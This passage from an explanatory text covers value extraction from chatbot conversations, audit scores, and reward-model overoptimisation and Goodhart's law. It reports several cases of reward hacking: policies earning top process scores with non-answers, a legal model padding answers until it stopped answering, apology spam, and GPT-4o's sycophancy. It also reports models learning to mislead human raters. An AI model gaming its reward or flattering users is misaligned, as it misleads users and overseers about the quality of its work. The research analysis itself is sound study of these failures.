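Survey questions may also reveal little about how a chatbot behaves with ordinary users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) instead took 700,000 real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. For each conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values expressed in the assistant's replies, describing each value in one to four words. To protect privacy, no person read these conversations.

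The list contained 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Three-quarters of the values each made up less than 0.04% of the total. Huang and colleagues used the same scores to estimate how common values were and to flag possible jailbreaks, where users had got round Claude's safeguards. They found these by looking for rare, undesirable values, and passed the cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

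Six reviewers checked the method's output on 80 other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback for research. They judged that the extracted values matched the conversation in 98.8% of cases, with a margin of 3.3 points. They also checked labels for how Claude had responded to the user's values, such as "mild support" or "strong resistance", and accepted 90.0% of them.

This validation supports the broad picture better than the individual percentages. The reviewers judged whether the program's list was reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than comparison with a list they had written themselves. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers agreed with one another. Eighty conversations are also too few to estimate how often the program detects a rare value or reports it falsely. The study reports strong resistance in 3.0% of conversations, but reviewers rejected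 10% of the response labels, so the true figure could be quite different, though many of those errors may have been harmless confusions between mild and strong support.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using Claude to study Claude may introduce bias, since its training emphasised helpfulness and may incline it to see helpfulness in the replies. They add that Claude might recognise some of the principles behind its replies better than another model would.

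Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, used the method to compare the values in 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. The researchers grouped the values into 339 broader ones and summarised them on four axes, including warmth versus rigour. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17 standard deviations. Across languages, Claude's replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian.

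These comparisons are sound only if the labelling errors are similar for every model and language. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models compared, also assigned the labels. Anthropic's team checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages. This is a good kind of test because the content stays the same while the language changes, but the team could not rule out some remaining bias. Anthropic points out that the results match what staff and users already thought of the models. This is reassuring, though the staff who described Sonnet 4.6 as warm work for the company that trained it.

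### Why an audit needs a score that training hasn't used

A developer who has a good audit score will be tempted to train the system on it. The score then no longer works as an audit, because the correction formula works only if the catch rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same, even when the true fault rate changes. Training on the score rewards any change that reduces the number of flags, including a shift from faults that the value model catches to faults that it misses.

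In the medical example, the value model misses 50 of the 1,000 faulty answers. Suppose training eliminates every kind of answer that it flags. If only the 50 missed faults remain, the chatbot has become much safer. But the score doesn't penalize those faults, so they might grow to 5,000 in a million. The value model flags nothing in either case, so its score no longer depends on how many faults there are. Its catch rate on the remaining faults and its J are both zero. Correcting with the old error rates gives an impossible fault rate of −1.1%.

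In practice, training is unlikely to remove every flagged answer, so the score may keep some of its value as evidence. The developer can't tell how much from the score alone, and has to measure the error rates again using human labels on the new version's answers. Those labels must cover answers the value model did not flag, because they include the faults it missed.

A separate value model can do part of the audit if training has never used its scores. It should also make different mistakes from the value model used in training. Two value models that learned from the same comparisons, or two judges from the same family, may miss the same faults, so the second may pass the faulty outputs that the first passed. The developer also has to avoid using the separate model's scores to choose between versions. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best audit score has selected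 partly for the audit's errors. To find out how safe that version is, the developer needs another value model or human reviewers to judge new outputs.

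## What happens when an optimiser is steered by a value model?

As optimisation pressure grows, the true value usually rises at first and often falls later. By 2022 many researchers had seen this overoptimisation but had not measured it carefully, because that takes a very large number of human judgements.

### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Gao and colleagues, the OpenAI team behind the best-of-60,000 run mentioned earlier, avoided this cost by replacing people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which supplied the reference score. They drew pairs of answers from a starting policy and labelled the answer with the higher reference score as the better one. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

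Each proxy learned from a limited sample of the reference model's choices, just as an ordinary reward model learns from a limited sample of people's choices. But the reference model could score any answer with little effort, so the team could track both scores as the optimisation pressure grew. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and PPO in others. They scaled the reference scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and a gain of 1 was one standard deviation. The reference score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

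### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each method. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: reference score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: reference score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast the score rises early on, and β describes how fast the gain wears away. Their values differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. The team chose the formulas by trying several on their data, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because the team chose it using runs up to n = 1,000 and its predictions then held up at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has not had an equally strict test. It also can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

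The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the reference score is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the value of d at the peak. Because the KL divergence is d², the whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence.

As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
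| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the largest possible gain. Best-of-60,000 does little better than best-of-4, although its proxy score would be far higher. Whether this proxy is adequate depends on what the team needs. If the team needs an average gain of at least 0.9, the proxy is adequate from n = 17 to about n = 2,800. If any average improvement over the starting policy is enough, the proxy is adequate up to about n = 24 million.

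For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at log d = α/β − 1 and a return to zero at log d = α/β. Since d is e times larger at the return to zero than at the peak, the gain disappears when the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

A larger proxy gave higher reference scores and a later peak. In reinforcement learning, β fell steadily as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, and β again fell. If β halves and α stays the same, the best-of-n formula gives a peak twice as high at four times the KL divergence. Because the trends were smooth, a team could use small proxies to predict roughly where the reference score would peak with a larger one.

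More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons barely changed the average training penalty on test data (0.684 instead of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693), but 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much optimisation a given number of comparisons allows.

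Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss perform equally well under best-of-1,000 selection, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. That would make a simple test more informative than the earlier comparisons of public reward models suggest. But these proxies shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes.

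The larger of the two policies was no quicker to exploit the proxy's flaws, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher reference score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from the same proxy. Its reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and reference scores. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy.

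### Why KL divergence can't compare the two methods

A KL divergence of 10 nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation in every method. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues found that the later decline also takes more. Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's answers, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the step before. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in their reinforcement learning runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

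*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a reinforcement learning run whose reference score peaked near a KL divergence of 100. Best-of-n would have to draw more than 10^43 answers to reach that divergence.

The two methods look more alike on a plot of reference score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in reference score, but its reference score then peaked higher than best-of-n's. KL divergence is still useful for tracking one method on one task, as in the fitted curves.

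### When people or answer keys supply the truth

A reference model can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues show which answers one small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", which is correct and had a reference score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, so the reference model rated it above the correct answer.

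This is only one question, and results for single questions are much noisier than averages. Mistakes that the proxy and the reference model share don't show up in the reference scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the gap between the proxy and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. Their labels were also perfectly consistent, which people's choices are not. For both reasons, the real decline could begin earlier than it does in their curves.

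OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, varying how strongly they were optimised against a reward model. Labellers compared the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, according to the labellers. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences.

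The same researchers tried ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When they used best-of-n to optimise for ROUGE, summary quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained only to imitate people, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policies trained with human feedback.

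The decline is easy to check on questions with known answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each question and used a public reward model to choose one. An answer counted as good only if it was correct.

| Question set | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
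| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Best-of-512 sampling has a KL divergence of only 5.2 nats, so the decline doesn't require extreme selection. On school mathematics, the reward model would still be useful to someone who stopped selecting near the peak. On BigBench-Hard, heavy selection removed nine-tenths of the correct answers.

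Human approval doesn't always show that an answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback raised people's approval of a model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points while hardly changing how often the answers were correct.

### Runs that take a different course

As optimisation increases, true reward may rise and then fall, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy need not cause any decline, since an error that is the same for every answer doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects.

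Ono and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design with newer models and two tasks. They measured how often another model, used for the reference judgements, ranked a policy's answer above one written by a person. The table gives their results for ordinary reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Policy | Win rate before training | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% |
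| Summarising Reddit posts | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% |

Three of the summarising policies ended far above where they started. Pythia 1B's gain was about the size of the spread between its runs. Both instruction-following policies ended below their starting points. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the team used the reference judgements to choose the training settings, and a developer without a reference model couldn't do that.

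A policy can therefore get worse after its peak and still end up much better than it started. In the summarising run that peaked near 100, the proxy's pairwise accuracy on the policy's current answers fell towards 50% as training went on, so by the end the policy was learning from a score that could hardly distinguish its better answers from its worse ones.

Developers can't avoid the problem by doing without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines at high KL divergence for DPO and related methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons.

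### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a piece of reasoning, which might make it harder for a policy to score well with bad reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. The test used problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high school students.

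They used two public process reward models in separate runs. The first, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success after each step, and they used the estimate after the last step as the score. During training the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%.

The second, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is built to find the first mistake, so an answer's score was that of its weakest step. The score reached a perfect 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a one-sentence statement that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mathematical mistake.

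Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork run had taught the policy by rewording its solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 after rewording. They attribute the lost 0.169, which is 43% of the gain, to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it is unlikely to reflect much better mathematics because accuracy was near zero.

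The team had also reworded ordinary solutions, and most scores changed by less than 0.1. That test used a larger Skywork model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a value model's scores can seem unaffected by style until a policy starts optimising for them.

The policy could solve almost none of the problems before training, so its accuracy could not fall much, and training rarely had a correct solution to reinforce. The runs are strong evidence that a policy can earn a near-perfect process score while getting almost no answers right. They are much weaker evidence about how a capable policy would perform on problems it is able to solve.

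### A legal model that stopped giving answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately built a poor value model to see what an optimiser would do with it. It scored legal answers on appearance:

proxy score = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each quantity is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at 3 in either direction. The score does not depend on whether the answer is right.

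Training Qwen3-8B with this score on 476 yes-or-no legal questions took about four hours on one processor. The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, but accuracy on 320 other questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps.

The 7% accuracy is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, possibly because many responses were cut off before the answer. The share of responses containing a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90.0% before training to 10.9% afterwards. The instructions asked for the answer on the last line, and each response could contain at most 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models write. Training raised the average length from 107 words to 193, which filled the limit.

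When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before, although this is based on only about 35 answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model had become worse at legal reasoning. Sahoo and Shenk ran it once, with one model, and a learned reward model would normally be less crude than their formula. Even so, someone with a legal question would have received a longer, more learned-looking response that didn't answer it.

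### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account of a failure in a deployed product. On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

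OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the existing signals score an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.20 to 1.15. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.33 to 1.28, and each round of training then makes flattery more common.

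Before launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and launched the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

The thumbs data had been useful before. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it can help people find bad answers. A bias towards agreeable answers makes the data less useful for this, because flattering answers attract few complaints, but the complaints users do make are still worth reading. OpenAI also used overall thumbs ratings, along with other measures, to compare a new version with the current one in trials with a small number of users. The bias does little harm to that comparison if both versions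 flatter users equally.

Neither use shows that the data are adequate as a reward. Training on them can increase the behaviour that users over-reward. In April, the trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback that the new version had been trained to attract. This probably helps explain why the trial looked so positive, though OpenAI says only that the trial lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

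Thumbs data were not entirely new to model training, either. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI lists thumbs feedback among the signals it uses to teach models its principles, and says the update went wrong because it focused too much on short-term feedback. The important change may therefore have been in how much influence the feedback had, or in what form it entered training.

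The thumbs signal's contribution to the sycophancy is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said changes to memory and the freshness of the data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, or with different weights on it, so it can't show whether a lighter use of the same data would have improved the model. After the rollback, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when users in a trial like the new version.

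## Why can a value model that serves light use fail under strong optimisation?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it to control something. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People now call both versions Goodhart's law. The law fits the experiments in which the proxy score kept rising while the reference score fell, but it doesn't explain those results or why best-of-16 so often works.

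*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These mechanisms often operate together but differ in how much damage they can do.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a reward model scores 16 letters of condolence and makes a random error on each. The letter with the highest score is probably one of the better ones, but the model has probably overrated it too, because overrated letters are more likely to score highest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

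Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between score and value no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the true value of an answer L hundred words long is L − L²/8, and raters have compared only answers of 100 to 200 words. Longer answers are better in that range, and a reward model that learns the straight line 0.25 + 0.625L is never wrong by more than about 0.03 there. For an answer of 1,000 words, the line predicts a value of 6.5, but the true value is −2.5. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

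A model can fail in the same way when it is right about the region it learned from but something else changes outside that region. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it was built for. A judge model that can read only the first 2,000 words of a report has a similar limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between noise and extreme cases to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because typical outputs don't reveal them.

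Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes what the score responds to without changing its cause. Careful answers tend to cite sources, so a reward model may learn to score citations highly, which can help it rank answers people have already written. If an engineer notices this and instructs the chatbot always to cite three sources, careful and careless answers will have the same number of citations, and the average score will rise without any gain in care. No answer has to be extreme for this to happen. Something similar probably happened in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, whose formula rewarded citations and legal terms. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the correlation between the proxy score and the true reward stayed near zero.

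In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Similarly, a value model that ranks answers on a help forum might overrate a friendly tone. This may be harmless until a seller discovers it and writes very friendly advertisements, which then appear above the useful answers. No earlier test could have found this link between the model's error and advertising, because the seller created it. A policy could exploit the value model in the same way if it understood the model and had a reason to manipulate it.

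*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that selection on noise doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The mathematics of noise supports the second objection, because the regularity weakens under such selection but doesn't collapse.

### Why noise alone doesn't reverse the gains

Let V be an output's true value, X the error, and U = V + X the proxy score. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero. The expected true value of an output with proxy score u is then

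expected V = R × u, where R = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

This is the same R that earlier linked pairwise accuracy to the gains from selection. The formula holds because the remainder V − RU is independent of U. Their covariance is Var(V) − R × Var(U), which is zero by the definition of R, and for normal variables zero covariance means independence. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the proxy score is, which leaves an expected value of R × u.

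If the standard deviation is 1 for true values and 0.5 for errors, R is 1/1.25, or 0.8. An output with a score of 3 then has an expected true value of 2.4, so the score overstates its value by 0.6 on average. An output with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 3.2, so it is still the better choice. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5, R would fall to 1/26. Selection would then achieve very little, but stronger selection would still do no harm on average.

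*Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with, because a user who knows R can scale the scores down. This correction makes expectations accurate, but it doesn't change which output scores highest when the errors are equally large for all outputs.

Gao and colleagues showed that the formula also holds approximately when errors aren't normal but stay within a narrow range. The reference scores in their experiments rose and then fell, so they concluded that independent noise of these kinds couldn't be the only cause. In their fitted curves, the reference score lags behind the proxy score early on, which they attribute to noise. They expect extremal effects to account for most of the later decline, which the constant β describes.

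### A loophole in one output out of 10,000

A small change to this example reverses the gains. The standard deviations stay at 1 for true values and 0.5 for errors, but one output in 10,000 is now a loophole with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −5. Only 0.02% of random pairs contain a loophole. The value model gets those pairs wrong, so its pairwise accuracy falls from 85.24% to 85.22%.

For best-of-n, the chance that none of the n outputs is a loophole is 0.9999ⁿ. When none is, best-of-n selects the ordinary output with the highest proxy score. Ordinary proxy scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118, so the winner's proxy score averages 1.118mₙ, where mₙ is the average highest value in n draws from a standard normal distribution. By the noise formula, 80% of that is true value, so the winner's true value averages 0.894mₙ.

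If at least one output is a loophole, it wins, because an ordinary output would have to be almost nine standard deviations above average to reach a score of 10. Putting the two cases together gives

expected true value = 0.9999ⁿ × 0.894mₙ − 5 × (1 − 0.9999ⁿ)

For n = 1,000, mₙ is 3.24 and the chance of avoiding a loophole is 0.9048. The expected true value is 0.9048 × 2.899 − 5 × 0.0952 = 2.623 − 0.476 ≈ 2.15.

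| Outputs drawn (n) | Chance that a loophole wins | True value if none does | Expected true value | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.58 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| 400 | 3.9% | 2.65 | 2.35 | 3.58 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.90 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 3.44 | −1.89 | 7.90 |

The expected true value peaks near n = 400 and falls below zero, the average without any selection, a little after n = 5,000. The proxy score rises throughout. Each extra draw brings a small gain from ordinary outputs and a small risk of a loophole. Light use is safe here because the gains shrink and the risk adds up only as n grows.

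A team that ran best-of-16 on 100 questions and read all 1,600 outputs would have only a 15% chance of seeing the loophole at all. Even if the loophole's true value were 0 instead of −5, the expected value at n = 10,000 would be 1.27, less than best-of-16 achieves.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to keep producing apologies to get the inflated scores, until training collapsed.

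### Heavy-tailed errors

The error on the loophole is 15 points, or thirty standard deviations of the ordinary errors. A normal distribution would practically never produce it. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values are rare but not nearly as rare as that. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

which means that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed.

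Suppose the errors are normal as before, except that one output in 1,000 instead has a large error, which is independent of true value and exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Outputs with proxy scores above 3 have an average true value of about 2.6, since most of them are good outputs with ordinary errors. The average falls to about 0.3 for scores above 10 and 0.03 for scores above 100, because almost all of these scores come from large errors. An output with an ordinary error scores above 10 less than once in 10¹⁸ draws, while a large error produces such a score about once in a million draws.

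Two groups of researchers have proved general versions of this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a true value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the score's errors follow an exponential distribution, the average true value of the selected outputs rises as selection gets stricter, then levels off. If the errors follow a power law, the average rises and then falls back towards 0.5, its level without selection. With power-law errors, further selection can start to lower the average once the share of outputs selected falls to about the ratio of the errors' standard deviation to that of the true values. This ratio is 0.14 when the correlation between score and true value is 0.99, so picking the top 1% may be too selective. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

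Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider true values with no upper limit and a proxy whose errors are independent of them. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed, selecting for ever higher proxy scores raises the average true value without limit. If the errors' tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, the average true value returns to its starting level while the proxy score keeps growing, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

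When errors are independent of true value, extreme selection can thus erase the whole gain, but it doesn't push the average true value below its starting point. The loophole example ends up lower because its error isn't independent of true value, since the output with the largest error is also one of the worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that this kind of dependence can make the average true value fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. In their example, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but worse outputs have errors with heavier tails.

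### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers train a policy with a KL penalty to keep it close to its starting point, where the reward model is reasonably accurate. This can fail when the reward model's scores have heavy tails, because the policy can then get a very high average score without moving far.

With the power-law errors from the previous example, the starting policy gives an output scoring above 1,000 about once in a trillion draws. Suppose the trained policy gives such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 points. The KL divergence is roughly 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻¹²), or about 0.22 nats, which is less than the divergence for best-of-4 sampling.

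The policy could get a similar gain with even less KL divergence by choosing rarer outputs. If one in every 100,000 of its draws scores above a million, the average score again rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004 nats. If the scores were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1.118, an average gain of 10 points would require at least 40 nats.

In both heavy-tailed cases, at least 99% of the policy's outputs are the same as before, so the average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues proved that whenever the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely raise its average. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true value.

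The theorem shows that such policies exist, but a training run may not find them. If a policy produces an output once in a trillion draws, training will almost certainly never sample that output and score it. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence, which allows some real improvement. They are less hopeful when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as some do. They argue from a toy model, not a theorem, that once a few exploits account for most of the score, the policy can get worse in quality with little effect on its score. This frees up divergence for exploits with even higher scores.

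### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They asked whether a heavy-tailed distribution would describe the scores well. The scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because the models read texts of limited length and there are only finitely many such texts.

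Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. So did the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to interpret, because one outlier suggested the distribution might have a heavy tail.

Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the team also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The best text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's ordinary output, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from the chatbot would be 13.35 nats, more than picking the best of 60,000 samples would produce. Heavy tails would instead allow a large gain in score with little divergence.

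The evidence therefore suggests light tails, but it comes from two fairly small models and an incomplete search. It also covers only the scores, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may be different, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. In a stock-trading system, for example, the true reward is profit, which is itself heavy-tailed.

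### Errors that depend on the true value

If real reward models have light tails, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

They give an example of how much it matters whether the error depends on true value. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The value model's error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Mediocre outputs therefore sometimes score far above their true value, while very good ones are scored accurately, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value.

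The average true value is 0.74 if someone keeps every output with a score above 1, but only 0.34 if they keep just those with scores above 3. Most outputs in this smaller group are mediocre but were scored too highly by the value model. The average never exceeds 1, however strict the selection becomes, whereas with independent errors it would rise without limit.

Dependence doesn't always do damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let value and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among outputs with proxy scores above a high threshold m, the average true value is then approximately

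(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

They proved that expected true value keeps rising with m as long as true value varies more than the error. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between true value and proxy score. In the jointly normal case, expected true value can therefore fall as m grows only if higher-scoring outputs tend to be worse from the start, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal that. A value model that passes the test and later does harm must have errors that are not jointly normal with true value.

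Majka and El-Mhamdi also study heavy-tailed errors that are largest on the worst outputs. The average true value of outputs scoring above m shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now describes the shape of the error's tail and a larger b means a thinner tail. Doubling m cuts the average to a quarter when b is 3 and to an eighth when b is 4. The damage therefore can't be predicted from the tail's weight alone. A thinner tail makes the decline faster here, because a very high score becomes even stronger evidence that the output is bad.

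### From the training data to the outputs an optimiser seeks

A reward model learns from one set of outputs, and the optimiser then produces another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting difference in how well the model predicts preferences the "reward-model generalization gap". For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, we can write down exactly how the outputs change. If λ is the constant that multiplies the penalty, the best policy for the combined objective gives each output a probability proportional to

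starting probability × e^(score/λ)

A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that errors then matter in proportion to these exponential weights, while an ordinary test weights every output by its frequency in the original data.

The weights can change suddenly as λ falls. In the loophole example, when λ is 2, a loophole's score of 10 multiplies its starting probability by e⁵, or 148. Loopholes then make up 1.3% of the policy's outputs, and the average true value is 0.43. When λ is 1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Loopholes, which hardly affect an accuracy test, then make up 54% of the outputs, and the average true value is −2.2.

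*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Each answer has a true chance of being acceptable and a spurious feature that raters happened to favour. The reward is 0.6 times the true chance of being acceptable plus 0.4 times the value of the spurious feature.

| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptance | Spurious feature | Reward |
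|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
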